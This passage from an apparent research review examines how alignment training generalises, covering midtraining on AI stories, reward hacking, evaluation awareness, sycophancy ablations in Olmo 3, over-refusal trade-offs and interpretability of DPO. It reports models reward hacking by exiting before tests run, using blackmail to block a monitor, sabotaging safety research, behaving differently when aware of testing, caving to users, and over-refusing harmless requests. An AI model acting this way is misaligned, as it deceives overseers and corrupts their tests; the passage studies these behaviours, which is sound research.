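OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used the less favourable order. Midtraining means training on documents between pretraining and the later stages. The researchers took a model similar in size to o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AIs choose the aligned action in a fictional scenario. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which AIs choose the misaligned action, and a third copy skipped this stage. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice and colleagues, 2026),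 which had reported that stories of bad AIs make a model behave worse and stories of good ones make it behave better. All three copies then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

On multiple-choice questions about the same kinds of scenario, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. The differences shrank further on questions drawn from a textbook. In chat tests, the copies that had read about good AIs and about bad AIs usually scored about the same, and both did as well as the third copy or better. In agentic tests, including Apollo Research's tests of covert actions (such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming), average scores didn't differ significantly. The copy trained on good AIs did best at not falsifying logs and worst on a task that involved checking long documents.

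Anthropic's corpus was about the same size as OpenAI's, so quantity doesn't explain why the two companies got such different results. Anthropic's documents described one character in detail, while OpenAI's showed various AIs making a single choice. The later training also differed. The results agree on blackmail, the one scenario both companies tested. It was the only one of OpenAI's chat tests in which documents about good AIs produced better conduct than documents about bad ones.

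OpenAI's middle result complicates the interpretation of Anthropic's. If stories of misconduct can also improve conduct, part of the benefit Anthropic found may come from exposure to the subject. OpenAI suggests that documents about either good or bad conduct could make the idea of alignment more prominent to the model, so that it learns good conduct more easily later. Anthropic compared training on its documents with training on no documents, which can't separate the effect of the constitution's content from the effect of exposure to the topic. Adding a model trained on an equal number of documents about badly behaved AIs would help separate the two effects.

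### Agreeing with a document and learning from it

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) set document training a harder task, protecting a model from later bad training. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had found that models that learned to do this on coding tasks could go on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, a form of emergent misalignment arising from reinforcement learning. The most reliable remedy they tested was an inoculation prompt that presented the cheating as acceptable.

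Such a prompt works only if the developer controls the later training and includes the prompt in it. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to teach the model the same idea beforehand. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Then they gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran.

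The documents changed the model's stated views as intended on every check. It described reward hacking favorably, held to this under hostile questioning and in debates, and expressed more approval of its own cheating than the original model did. But once it had learned to cheat, it became broadly misaligned. The researchers averaged ten measures, eight from an automated audit and two from honeypots about blackmail and framing a colleague, with higher scores meaning more misconduct. The four runs that began with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without documents or any other protection scored between 0.25 and 0.36, so the documents had made the problem worse. Inoculation prompts kept scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

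The documents also caused some misconduct before any cheating, on a test where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitor from being installed. Leaving that test out didn't change the overall result.

Document training did succeed at a different task in the same study. The researchers wrote about 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers prefer consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge actions by their results. The original model had no such association, and cheating made its answers noticeably more consequentialist only after it was trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association that shapes how later training affects the model, but don't easily override an old one, such as the association between cheating and bad character that a model learns in pretraining.

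On this account, whether the effects of Anthropic's documents should last depends on whether the documents add something new or displace what the model has already learned. They add a detailed description of Claude, but they are also meant to displace the rogue AIs the model has already met in science fiction. The fall in blackmail shows that the documents changed conduct in a scenario they never mentioned, but not what would happen if later training rewarded misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues expressly don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

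*Shallow Beliefs* covers only one model and one environment, and it used small adapters where full training might have had a deeper effect. The paper acknowledges that a developer's constitutional training is probably larger and may be more effective. Its training documents were also unusual because they promoted something the model had learned to associate with dishonesty, while a constitution mostly recommends what people already consider good. But the paper also cites a 2026 study by Khursheed, Sosis and Roger in which adding documents to constitutional chat examples brought no improvement and left more misconduct that appeared only under certain conditions. The practical lesson for developers is that a model's agreement with the documents is poor evidence of how it will respond to its next round of training.

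### Rewarding traits in realistic conversations

Developers can also train a model on principles through reinforcement learning alone. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes the OpenAI experiment that mixed a little data on traits such as truthfulness into a general run and used no synthetic documents. The experiment compared the trait-trained model with models that started from the same point and used the same compute, so it was better controlled than a comparison of released models. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks outside its training, including tests of sycophancy, deception and reward hacking.

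Training on trait data with all health and science conversations removed still improved answers to medical questions, judged by criteria that physicians wrote. The model resisted prompts that told it to adopt a bad persona, but it responded just as well as the baseline to prompts that asked for more helpful health advice. This is reassuring because training that makes good conduct persistent might also make a model stubborn in general, as happened with some of the models trained against sycophancy.

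In a further test relevant to the question raised in *Shallow Beliefs*, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice. One had already been through the trait training, and the other had been through no reinforcement learning. The trait-trained model lost somewhat less quality on health questions, and its conduct on other subjects worsened far less. As the researchers point out, ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection, so the test needs to be repeated with the compute-matched baseline.

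The experiment shows that a modest amount of general data can help broadly, but it does not compare training on principles with a targeted fix. The baseline had no extra data against deception or sycophancy, and a model trained specifically against either might have done better on that benchmark while doing worse on others. The experiment therefore does not show how much improvement on any one fault a developer gives up by choosing general data.

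### When the test becomes training data

A developer can use a honeypot to test a model for a fault or to train the model to reduce it, but training on the honeypot can make it impossible to use as a test. Kutasov and colleagues call training directly on the test distribution risky because it can hide misalignment without removing much of it.

The loss of information is easy to calculate. Let $M$ mean that a model is broadly misaligned and $A$ that it isn't. After the model passes a test, the probability of $M$ is

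$$P(M\mid\text{pass})=\frac{P(M)\,P(\text{pass}\mid M)}{P(M)\,P(\text{pass}\mid M)+P(A)\,P(\text{pass}\mid A)}.$$

Suppose that $P(M)$, the probability that a model is misaligned, starts at 30%, and that aligned models pass 95% of the time and misaligned ones 10%. A pass then lowers the probability of misalignment to about 4%. If training on similar scenarios raises the pass rates to 99% for aligned models and 90% for misaligned ones, while changing nothing else, a pass lowers that probability only to 28%, so the developer learns less from a pass even though models pass more often.

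Training on different material, such as the advice conversations, avoids the direct form of this problem, but an indirect form remains. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many variants of their datasets was one of the most important parts of the work, and they judged the variants largely by the honeypots. Choosing the best of many datasets by one test favours whatever raises that score, including features that matter nowhere else. A fall from 22% to 1% is too large to attribute to lucky selection, and the broader assessment gives some independent support. But a developer who repeats this process for years with the same tests will gradually optimise for them, even if no test scenario enters the training data. The usual remedy in machine learning is to keep some tests out of the selection process and look at them rarely.

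Models can also behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic pretrained both models in these experiments before it published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data couldn't have included descriptions of it, but later models' data may. Training on thousands of artificial dilemmas could also teach a model to recognise when a dilemma is artificial. OpenAI lists this as a possible effect of document training that its own experiment didn't measure.

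*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post from November 2026, discusses the figures Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored how far awareness of being in a test had shaped the model's choices. In 43% of the transcripts, the score was high enough to connect that awareness to something the model did, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction, so nobody can correct the audit results for it.

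These tests influence decisions about safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the company's alignment assessment as one of several reasons to think that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is unlikely. One limitation it lists is that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly light and its only source was Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it could check the reasoning but couldn't establish independently whether training had weakened the tests. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions.

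Anthropic's argument also relies on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company concedes that these may be stronger than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. If later models gain strong covert capabilities, the argument will have to rest more on alignment tests. Those tests will be less reliable evidence for a developer that has trained on them or tuned datasets against them for several generations.

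## Ablations of whole training pipelines

Released models differ in too many ways to show which change to their training improved their behavior. In an ablation, researchers narrow this down by rerunning a training pipeline with one ingredient removed or replaced and everything else kept the same. This can reveal which part of general training created a fault, and so whether another round of that training is likely to fix it or bring it back. Experiments that add a small fix to a finished model can't identify the source of the fault, because the model they start from already has it. Without retraining, researchers can also test the copies of a model saved after each stage, which shows when a fault appeared but not what caused it.

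Most companies don't publish their data or these intermediate copies. Much of the evidence therefore comes from Olmo 3 and the older Tülu 3, two open recipes by the Allen Institute for AI. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes the older recipe.

### When Olmo 3 became sycophantic

Blank and colleagues tested Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter chat model after each stage of post-training. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 models in their study answered correctly, so differences in knowledge couldn't affect the results. After the model answered correctly, the user objected either in one of 11 ways that proposed no other answer, from "Are you sure?" to a demand for an immediate correction, or in one of six ways that named a wrong option. The table gives the percentage of correct answers the model abandoned.

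| Model | Objection without an alternative | Objection naming a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 12.5 | 97.5 |
| After DPO | 31.6 | 96.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 33.0 | 94.5 |

The main result, shown in the first column, is that reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and chat reversed none of the rise from the general preference stage.

The second column, from the paper's appendix, limits that result. After SFT, the model already gave in almost every time the user supplied a wrong answer. So DPO made a model that already yielded to specific suggestions yield to vaguer objections as well. The test format may exaggerate both rates, because the model had to reply with a single letter and could not argue.

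### Neutral pairs and the models that wrote them

About half of Olmo 3's preference pairs have a chosen response from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, which guarantees a clear difference in quality. For nearly all the others, GPT-4.1 picked the best and worst responses from a pool of 23 models. When Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT model on each half separately, the Qwen pairs alone made it more sycophantic than the full dataset had. The GPT-judged pairs alone raised its sycophancy rate only to 21.1%.

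The preference pairs don't obviously reward sycophancy. An AI judge read all 259,786 pairs and found that 5.9% of chosen responses agreed with a view the user had expressed, compared with 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was chosen 10.6% of the time. The data therefore favour correcting the user, unlike the biased ratings that Shapira and colleagues' theory starts from.

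The explanation Blank and colleagues propose concerns the writers. If model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best accounts for the labels is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}.$$

Training on this reward moves the model towards whatever $C$ does more often than $R$. If $C$ gives in to objections more often, the trained model may also start giving in more often, even though the pairs contain no such objections. The researchers summarise each pair of writers by $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which $C$ and $R$ give in. Olmo 3's original writers were Qwen3-32B, which gives in 13.6% of the time, and Qwen3-0.6B, which gives in 0.6% of the time, so their value is about 3.1. Across models trained with many pairs of writers, this value explained 76% of the variation in sycophancy.

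However, larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, and the study doesn't fully separate the two. The strongest results all involve Qwen3-0.6B. Without the six pairs of writers that include it, the published rates give an $R^2$ of only about 0.2. In two model families, the larger writer was less sycophantic, which allows a more direct test.

| Wrote the chosen responses | Wrote the rejected responses | Their own rates (%) | Rate of the trained model (%) |
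|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | 27.1 and 46.4 | 11.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | 46.4 and 27.1 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3 and 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7 and 5.3 | 6.6 |

The trained model was more sycophantic when the chosen responses came from the more sycophantic of the OLMo 2 writers, and also when they came from the larger of the Qwen3 writers. So a difference in the writers' ability, or something that goes with it, probably matters too.

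Swapping Olmo 3's original writers nearly eliminated sycophancy, but it isn't a usable fix because accuracy on the full set of MMLU questions fell from 56.3% to 39.3%. Accuracy fell partly because the model became so wordy that the test cut off many replies before the answer.

### Why removing suspect examples didn't help

If a few bad examples caused the sycophancy, a developer could delete them. Blank and colleagues tried this. They measured how the model's activations on the test questions changed between SFT and DPO, then scored each training pair by how closely the difference between its two responses matched that change. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs had little effect on sycophancy. The same method had previously reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% by deleting 30,000 pairs.

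A second method selected pairs whose chosen response becomes relatively more probable when the model is told to yield to social pressure. Training on the top 25,000 of these pairs made the model at most three points more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs.

Random subsets of the Qwen pairs help explain why filtering failed. The rate was 14.3% after training on 10,000 pairs, 27.3% on 50,000 and 31.1% on 75,000, which is about the same as on the full dataset. Removing 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs leaves 200,000, far more than the model needs to learn the habit. If nearly every pair contributes a little to the habit, a filter has to remove most of the data before it helps.

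*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a similar pattern in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 for a different trait, the ability to detect when researchers insert a concept into the model's activations. After DPO on all the data, the model's correct detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 14.4 percentage points. No single subject area was necessary, since leaving out any one of the eight still gave a difference of 8.3 to 14.2 points. Multilingual data seemed to matter most, since it gave 14.9 points on its own.

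Filtering can work on other data. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradient of each of 939,343 Tülu 3 fine-tuning examples with the gradients of unsafe responses, and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar. Training on the rest reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that searches automatically for text that makes a model comply, by up to 22%. General ability mostly stayed about the same or improved. Many of the removed examples looked harmless, such as failed tool calls and arithmetic word problems.

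The kind of data may explain why this filter worked and the other didn't. Fine-tuning examples from many sources can differ greatly in how much harm they do. In half of Olmo 3's preference data, the same two models generated every pair, so every pair reflects the same difference between the two models.

These results show problems with both ways of fixing sycophancy, since broad retraining can make a model more sycophantic and targeted data cleaning may not remove the problem. But a general preference stage doesn't have to increase sycophancy. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, sycophancy fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% after reinforcement learning. When Blank and colleagues kept the Tülu prompts but had the two Qwen models used for Olmo 3 write the responses, DPO raised sycophancy to 27.0%.

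Blank and colleagues suggest using chosen and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic, for example by having a judge select from a large pool. That could somewhat reduce general ability. In a development test by Ettinger and colleagues, the model averaged between 57 and 58 on nine benchmarks with either the Qwen pairs or the GPT-judged pairs alone, and 60.4 with both.

### Whether another loss would do better

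Blank and colleagues also fine-tuned the SFT model on the chosen responses alone. Its rate of giving in rose to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's, so imitating Qwen3-32B had some effect, but the contrast with the rejected responses had more. They then tried six other losses that use both chosen and rejected responses, and all six produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, with rates from 32.4% to 44.5%. The highest figure is unreliable because nearly half of that model's replies contained no readable answer. ORPO, which combines ordinary SFT on the chosen response with a penalty on the rejected one, reached 44.1%.

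ORPO did much better in *Objective Matters*, a comparison by Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four other small models on harmless material, such as school mathematics and legal questions. They compared SFT, DPO, ORPO, training with a KL penalty, inoculation prompts, and conditional fine-tuning, which puts a label such as "safe" before each example. Then they measured how often five kinds of jailbreak succeeded.

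Models trained on up to 50,000 tokens hardly differed in safety across objectives. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time against the Llama model trained with ORPO and 9.3% against the one trained with inoculation prompts, but the ORPO model solved 60.0% of test problems while the inoculation-prompted model solved 73.5%.

The paper's averages over all training sizes give little support to its conclusion that SFT and DPO leave models more vulnerable. On mathematics, the success rate was 6.8% for ORPO, 8.5% for SFT, 9.1% for DPO and 11.5% for the KL penalty. On the other three datasets, the rates for all six objectives were between 10.8% and 12.4%, and these differences are within the margin of error.

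The objectives differed more clearly in what the paper calls persona drift, which here means a growing tendency to give answers typical of Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic people. Drift appeared after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens with SFT, DPO and inoculation prompts, but was not significant with ORPO or the KL penalty. Truthfulness hardly changed with most objectives. Even the longest of these runs was tiny compared with a full pipeline, since SFT for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter chat model used 3.4 billion tokens.

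DPO and ORPO also used more information than ordinary SFT in this comparison, because their rejected responses included unsafe ones that SFT did not train on. A contrastive loss strengthens whatever separates the chosen from the rejected responses, which was partly safety in this study and the habits of Qwen3-32B in the Olmo 3 study. This may be why ORPO protected the model here but made Olmo 3 more sycophantic.

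### Preference training in one domain, tested in another

A preference stage can also improve a model mainly on the kind of material it covers. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to summarise informal Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the Llama model's summary to the human-written reference. PPO is the reinforcement learning method behind InstructGPT.

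| Training | Reddit posts (%) | News articles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT on Reddit data | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| DPO on Reddit data | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| PPO on Reddit data | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| GRPO on Reddit data | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| SFT on a larger model's news summaries | 95.7 | 83.4 |

DPO's score drops by 31.8 points from Reddit posts to news, while GRPO's drops by only 3.8. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods such as DPO generalise poorly, but the three preference methods did about equally well on news, and DPO's drop is larger because it did so much better on Reddit posts. The result also depends on the model, since training OLMo-3-7B with DPO on Reddit data left it at about 41% in both domains, close to where it began.

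Training on data from the new domain helped far more than any change to the loss function. Training on a tenth of the larger model's summaries worked as well as training on all of them. But these summaries made the outputs much more alike, and an AI judge may simply like the style of AI summaries. In a second test, on questions to engineers and cooks, performance differed little between domains. But one model trained on engineering answers explained roast turkey largely in terms of heat and fat management, and the judge still counted such answers as helpful.

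The Olmo 3 team varied breadth more directly in its reinforcement learning stage. When it trained only on following precise instructions, general chat scores fell as scores on that skill rose. Training on a mixture of tasks improved instruction following about as much and kept chat quality high. The mixture included a reward for good chat answers, so the result shows that rewarding a skill helps preserve it, but not necessarily that variety itself helps.

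### Adding and removing safety data

The Tülu 3 team trained its 8-billion-parameter model with and without the safety examples in its SFT data. Without them, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while the average on the other eleven tests fell by only 0.6 points. A score of 74.7 is well above the 43.5 and 47.8 of two other open models of similar size, so the general data probably made the model more cautious too. The team also found that including harmless prompts that resemble ones the model should refuse helped prevent over-refusal, but reports no separate figure for this.

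*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that when reasoning models were trained on safety data alone, attacks succeeded 1.3–2.0% of the time, but the models refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests. Adding 100 harmless examples greatly reduced over-refusal but raised the attack success rate to 4.0–7.3%. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that in OpenAI's reinforcement learning experiments, a larger share of safety prompts made models safer but slightly more prone to over-refusal. The balance between prompts to refuse and prompts to answer largely determined whether models more often complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

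The published ablations of safety data for Olmo 3 measure only general skills, and their results are mixed. Adding safety data to a small SFT mixture raised the average score from 39.2 to 40.9 for a reasoning model but lowered it from 29.0 to 27.0 for a chat model. Removing safety prompts from the DPO mixture lowered the average from 54.3 to 51.0, mostly because the score on a coding test fell by 17.5 points. The safety prompts probably weren't teaching the model to program, and adding more coding prompts lowered the same score by almost as much, so these differences are weak evidence about the effect of safety data in particular.

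The saved copies of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 chat model are more informative about over-refusal because they show how it handled both harmful jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts written in the same style.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) | Overall safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 83.5 | 86.9 | 92.1 |
| After DPO | 51.5 | 99.6 | 88.9 |
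| After reinforcement learning | 60.5 | 98.8 | 89.5 |

The general preference stage almost eliminated over-refusal on this test, but the model then complied with nearly three times as many harmful prompts. The overall score mostly hid this change, falling by only 3.2 points, because it averages many tests. Qwen3-32B, which wrote training responses for Olmo, refused 25.7% of the harmful prompts and answered 99.3% of the harmless ones on the same test, so Olmo may have learned Qwen's behavior here as well. No one has tested this by training Olmo on responses from a different model.

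Putting safety data earlier in the pipeline may help. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded 11.4% of the time after SFT on safety data that the model had written itself. Adding a stage of safety training before SFT lowered that rate to 5.9% and raised the model's usefulness score from 63.7% to 75.0%. The source of the responses again mattered, as SFT on responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the earlier stage, made the model more useful than SFT on its own responses did, but attacks succeeded 26.2% of the time.

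### Gaps in the published ablations

An ablation measures an ingredient's effect in one pipeline. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of Pythia, an open model, that differed only in whether the last stretch of pretraining used web text or safety-related text. After the same SFT, they performed about equally well, but the same DPO recipe then reduced refusals of harmful requests more in the web-text version. Reinforcement learning on one task also lowered the refusal rate more in the web-text version, by 18.2 points compared with 10.5 in the safety-text version. A preference dataset that seems harmless in one model may therefore do more damage in another, even if the two perform similarly beforehand.

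Another limitation is that Blank and colleagues trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested only one form of sycophancy. A much larger model might be less influenced by its writers, or might pick up subtler differences between them.

None of these studies ablates reinforcement learning on long agentic tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps and may find ways to cheat. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning covered mathematics, code, instructions and chat, so its small effect on sycophancy is weak evidence about agentic training. The leading companies could run such ablations on their own pipelines, but they rarely publish them. One of the few exceptions is the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, which changed only the safety training in an OpenAI pipeline, and outsiders can't rerun it without the data.

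The most useful missing experiment for choosing between a targeted fix and a refresh would compare them within the same pipeline, and an open model would be enough. Researchers could start both runs from Olmo 3's SFT model. In one, they would expand the existing preference data with a few thousand pairs that discourage caving. In the other, they would replace the writers of the general pairs. They would then measure sycophancy, acceptance of valid corrections and general ability in both resulting models.

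## Measurements inside the model before and after training

Training can stop a model from flattering users by removing whatever produced the flattery, or by leaving it in place and counteracting it. The outputs may look the same either way, so researchers have compared models' weights and activations before and after training. Most of this work examines targeted training, but one recent study also covers broad retraining.

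### What the tools can prove

A language model represents each token as a long vector of numbers, which every layer updates. A probe uses such a vector to predict, for example, whether the model is about to give in to the user. Researchers usually report the probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high score shows that the vectors contain the information needed for the prediction, but not that the model uses it.

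Researchers can look for traces of an old fault by training a probe on the faulty model and applying it unchanged to the repaired one. If the probe still works, part of the old pattern is still readable, but if it fails, the pattern may be gone or may have moved to a different direction in the model's activations.

Activation patching tests whether particular heads or neurons affect a model's output. Researchers run the model twice, copy the activations of those parts from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. They can also copy activations from a repaired model into the original to measure how much of the repair those parts can reproduce.

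Ablating a direction removes one piece of information from the activations. If $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is a direction of length 1, the activation $\mathbf{a}$ becomes

$$\mathbf{a}'=\mathbf{a}-(\mathbf{a}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}})\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}.$$

Removing the component of $(3,2)$ along $\hat{\mathbf{d}}=(1,0)$, for instance, leaves $(0,2)$. If the model then behaves differently, its behaviour depended on something along that direction. If its behaviour doesn't change, another part of the model may be compensating, so this is only weak evidence that the model didn't use the direction.

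The meaning of a direction depends on which examples the researcher contrasted to find it, so none of these tools reveals it. Much of the disagreement about sycophancy arises because researchers choose different examples.

### Toxic text in GPT-2

The idea that preference training hides a fault without removing it owes much to Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They studied toxic language in GPT-2 Medium, a small and now very old model. In each layer, a block of 4,096 neurons adds to the current activation $\mathbf{x}$:

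$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_i f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

The key vector $\mathbf{k}_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ responds, and the value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ is what the neuron adds. The function $f$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into negative numbers near zero.

Lee and colleagues trained a probe on 561,808 online comments and looked for value vectors pointing in the same direction as the probe. Several promoted swear words and insults. The researchers then used DPO to make the model prefer ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences to toxic ones. The average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

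Training barely changed the toxic vectors. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training. But many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the activations so that they no longer matched the toxic neurons' keys. Suppose a toxic neuron has the key $(1,0)$ and the activation is $(2,1)$, which gives a response of about 2. If training shifts the activation to $(0.1,1)$, the response drops to about 0.05, even though the neuron hasn't changed.

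To test this account, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by 10. The toxicity score rose back to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text no worse than before. This shows that the trained model could still produce toxic text through those neurons. It is weaker evidence that the model would become toxic again in normal use, because multiplying the keys does more than undo the shift. It would have made the neurons ten times as responsive even in the original model.

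### Many small shifts

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up co-written by Lee, found this account incomplete. In each of four models before DPO, the researchers set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. If quieting these neurons explained the repair, toxicity should have fallen about as much as it did with DPO, but it fell only 2.5% to 24% as much. The toxicity scores in the table come from a different classifier, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

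| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the rest of the effect to small shifts across the whole network. The last column divides neurons into four groups, by whether they push the output towards or away from toxic text and whether their activation starts out positive or negative. DPO lowered the activations of neurons that push towards toxic text and raised those of neurons that push away from it. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons moved the model away from toxicity and the rest moved it towards toxicity, so the overall reduction in toxicity was the net effect of changes that partly cancelled out.

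The patching results are strong evidence against an explanation based on a few toxic neurons. They are weaker evidence that the four groups are natural parts of the model, because together the groups contain every neuron whose change reduced toxicity. Patching only these neurons leaves out the changes that increased toxicity, which probably explains why patching reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two of the models.

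Both studies conclude that the harmful capability survives. Yang and colleagues call it "thinly masked" and suggest that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network might bring it back. Both papers also suggest that the shifts are small because DPO penalises moving away from the reference model. Neither study tested broad training, so they can't show whether it would have changed the model more deeply.

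### Changing the suspect weights directly

Another approach was to edit the weights thought to be responsible for unsafe responses. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called DINM, which finds the layer where the activations for a safe and an unsafe response differ most. It then trains one weight matrix in that layer to make the safe response more probable, using a single example and a KL penalty on an ordinary request.

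This edit is about as targeted as training can be, yet its effect transferred widely. On new harmful questions combined with new jailbreak prompts, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of safe responses rose from 21% to 78% after the edit, and Mistral-7B's from 49% to 94%. Both models lost some general ability. Llama's score on trivia questions fell from 55.2 to 53.4 and Mistral's from 51.2 to 47.5, and both got worse at summarising. The benchmark doesn't measure over-refusal, so some of the safety gain could come from the models refusing too much.

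Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT and DPO bypass the toxic weights, while DINM makes those weights less toxic. But the layer that best separates safe from unsafe text is not necessarily the layer that produces unsafe text. Retraining the edited models on a little harmful data would have tested more directly whether the edits had removed the toxicity.

### A refresh and a targeted fix

More recent work has moved from toxicity to sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied both a general refresh and a targeted fix. The test prompts follow the template "I believe the answer to 'q' is w. Am I correct?", where q is a trivia question and w is a wrong answer. A yes counts as sycophantic.

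Pandey first ranked each model's attention heads in two ways: by how much a head's output differs between prompts where the user is wrong and prompts where the user is right, and by how much it differs between false and true statements with no user opinion attached. In twelve open models, the two rankings shared 40–87% of their top heads. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Pandey compared the top 72 of 5,120 heads from each ranking. Two random sets of 72 would share about one head.

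Pandey compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights but newer post-training from Meta. The sycophancy rate fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of heads shared by the two rankings fell only from 57 to 51. Ablating the direction that separates wrong users from right ones raised sycophancy by 10.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1 and by 27 points in Llama-3.3.

For the targeted fix, Pandey used DPO with 1,000 preference pairs to train small adapters on two models. The preferred reply disagreed with the user in the half of the pairs where the user was wrong and agreed in the half where the user was right, so the model couldn't succeed by always disagreeing. Pandey also ran a sham version with the same prompts but randomly chosen preferred replies, to check whether DPO training of any kind would change the internal measurements.

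The internal measure is the AUROC of a probe trained to distinguish users who are wrong from users who are right, then tested on distinguishing false statements from true ones. For Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B trained with general DPO, the table instead reports the correlation between the two rankings of attention heads.

| Training | Change in sycophancy | Internal measure before | Internal measure after |
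|---|---|---|---|
| General refresh, Llama-3.1 to 3.3 | 39% → 3.5% | 57 of 72 heads shared | 51 of 72 heads shared |
| General DPO, Mistral-7B to Zephyr-7B | 3.6 times as high | correlation 0.846 | correlation 0.848 |
| Targeted DPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 28% → 2% | AUROC 0.844 | AUROC 0.836 |
| Targeted DPO, Gemma-2-2B | 52% → 28% | AUROC 0.674 | AUROC 0.648 |

With sham training, the AUROC was 0.843 for Mistral and 0.676 for Gemma. The changes after the real training were larger, but their point estimates stayed within the margin of 0.05 that Pandey set in advance. Establishing that nothing important changed would require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within that margin, and Pandey reports only that the intervals for the separate conditions overlap. The adapters also changed only part of each attention layer, so deeper training might have affected the probe more.

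The study doesn't allow a direct comparison of the refresh with the targeted fix, because they involved different models of very different sizes and different internal measures. The refresh is also a natural experiment, and its training data is unknown. If Meta's new training included many examples of standing up to mistaken users, part of the drop from 39% to 3.5% would be the result of a targeted fix.

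### Masked, or still needed

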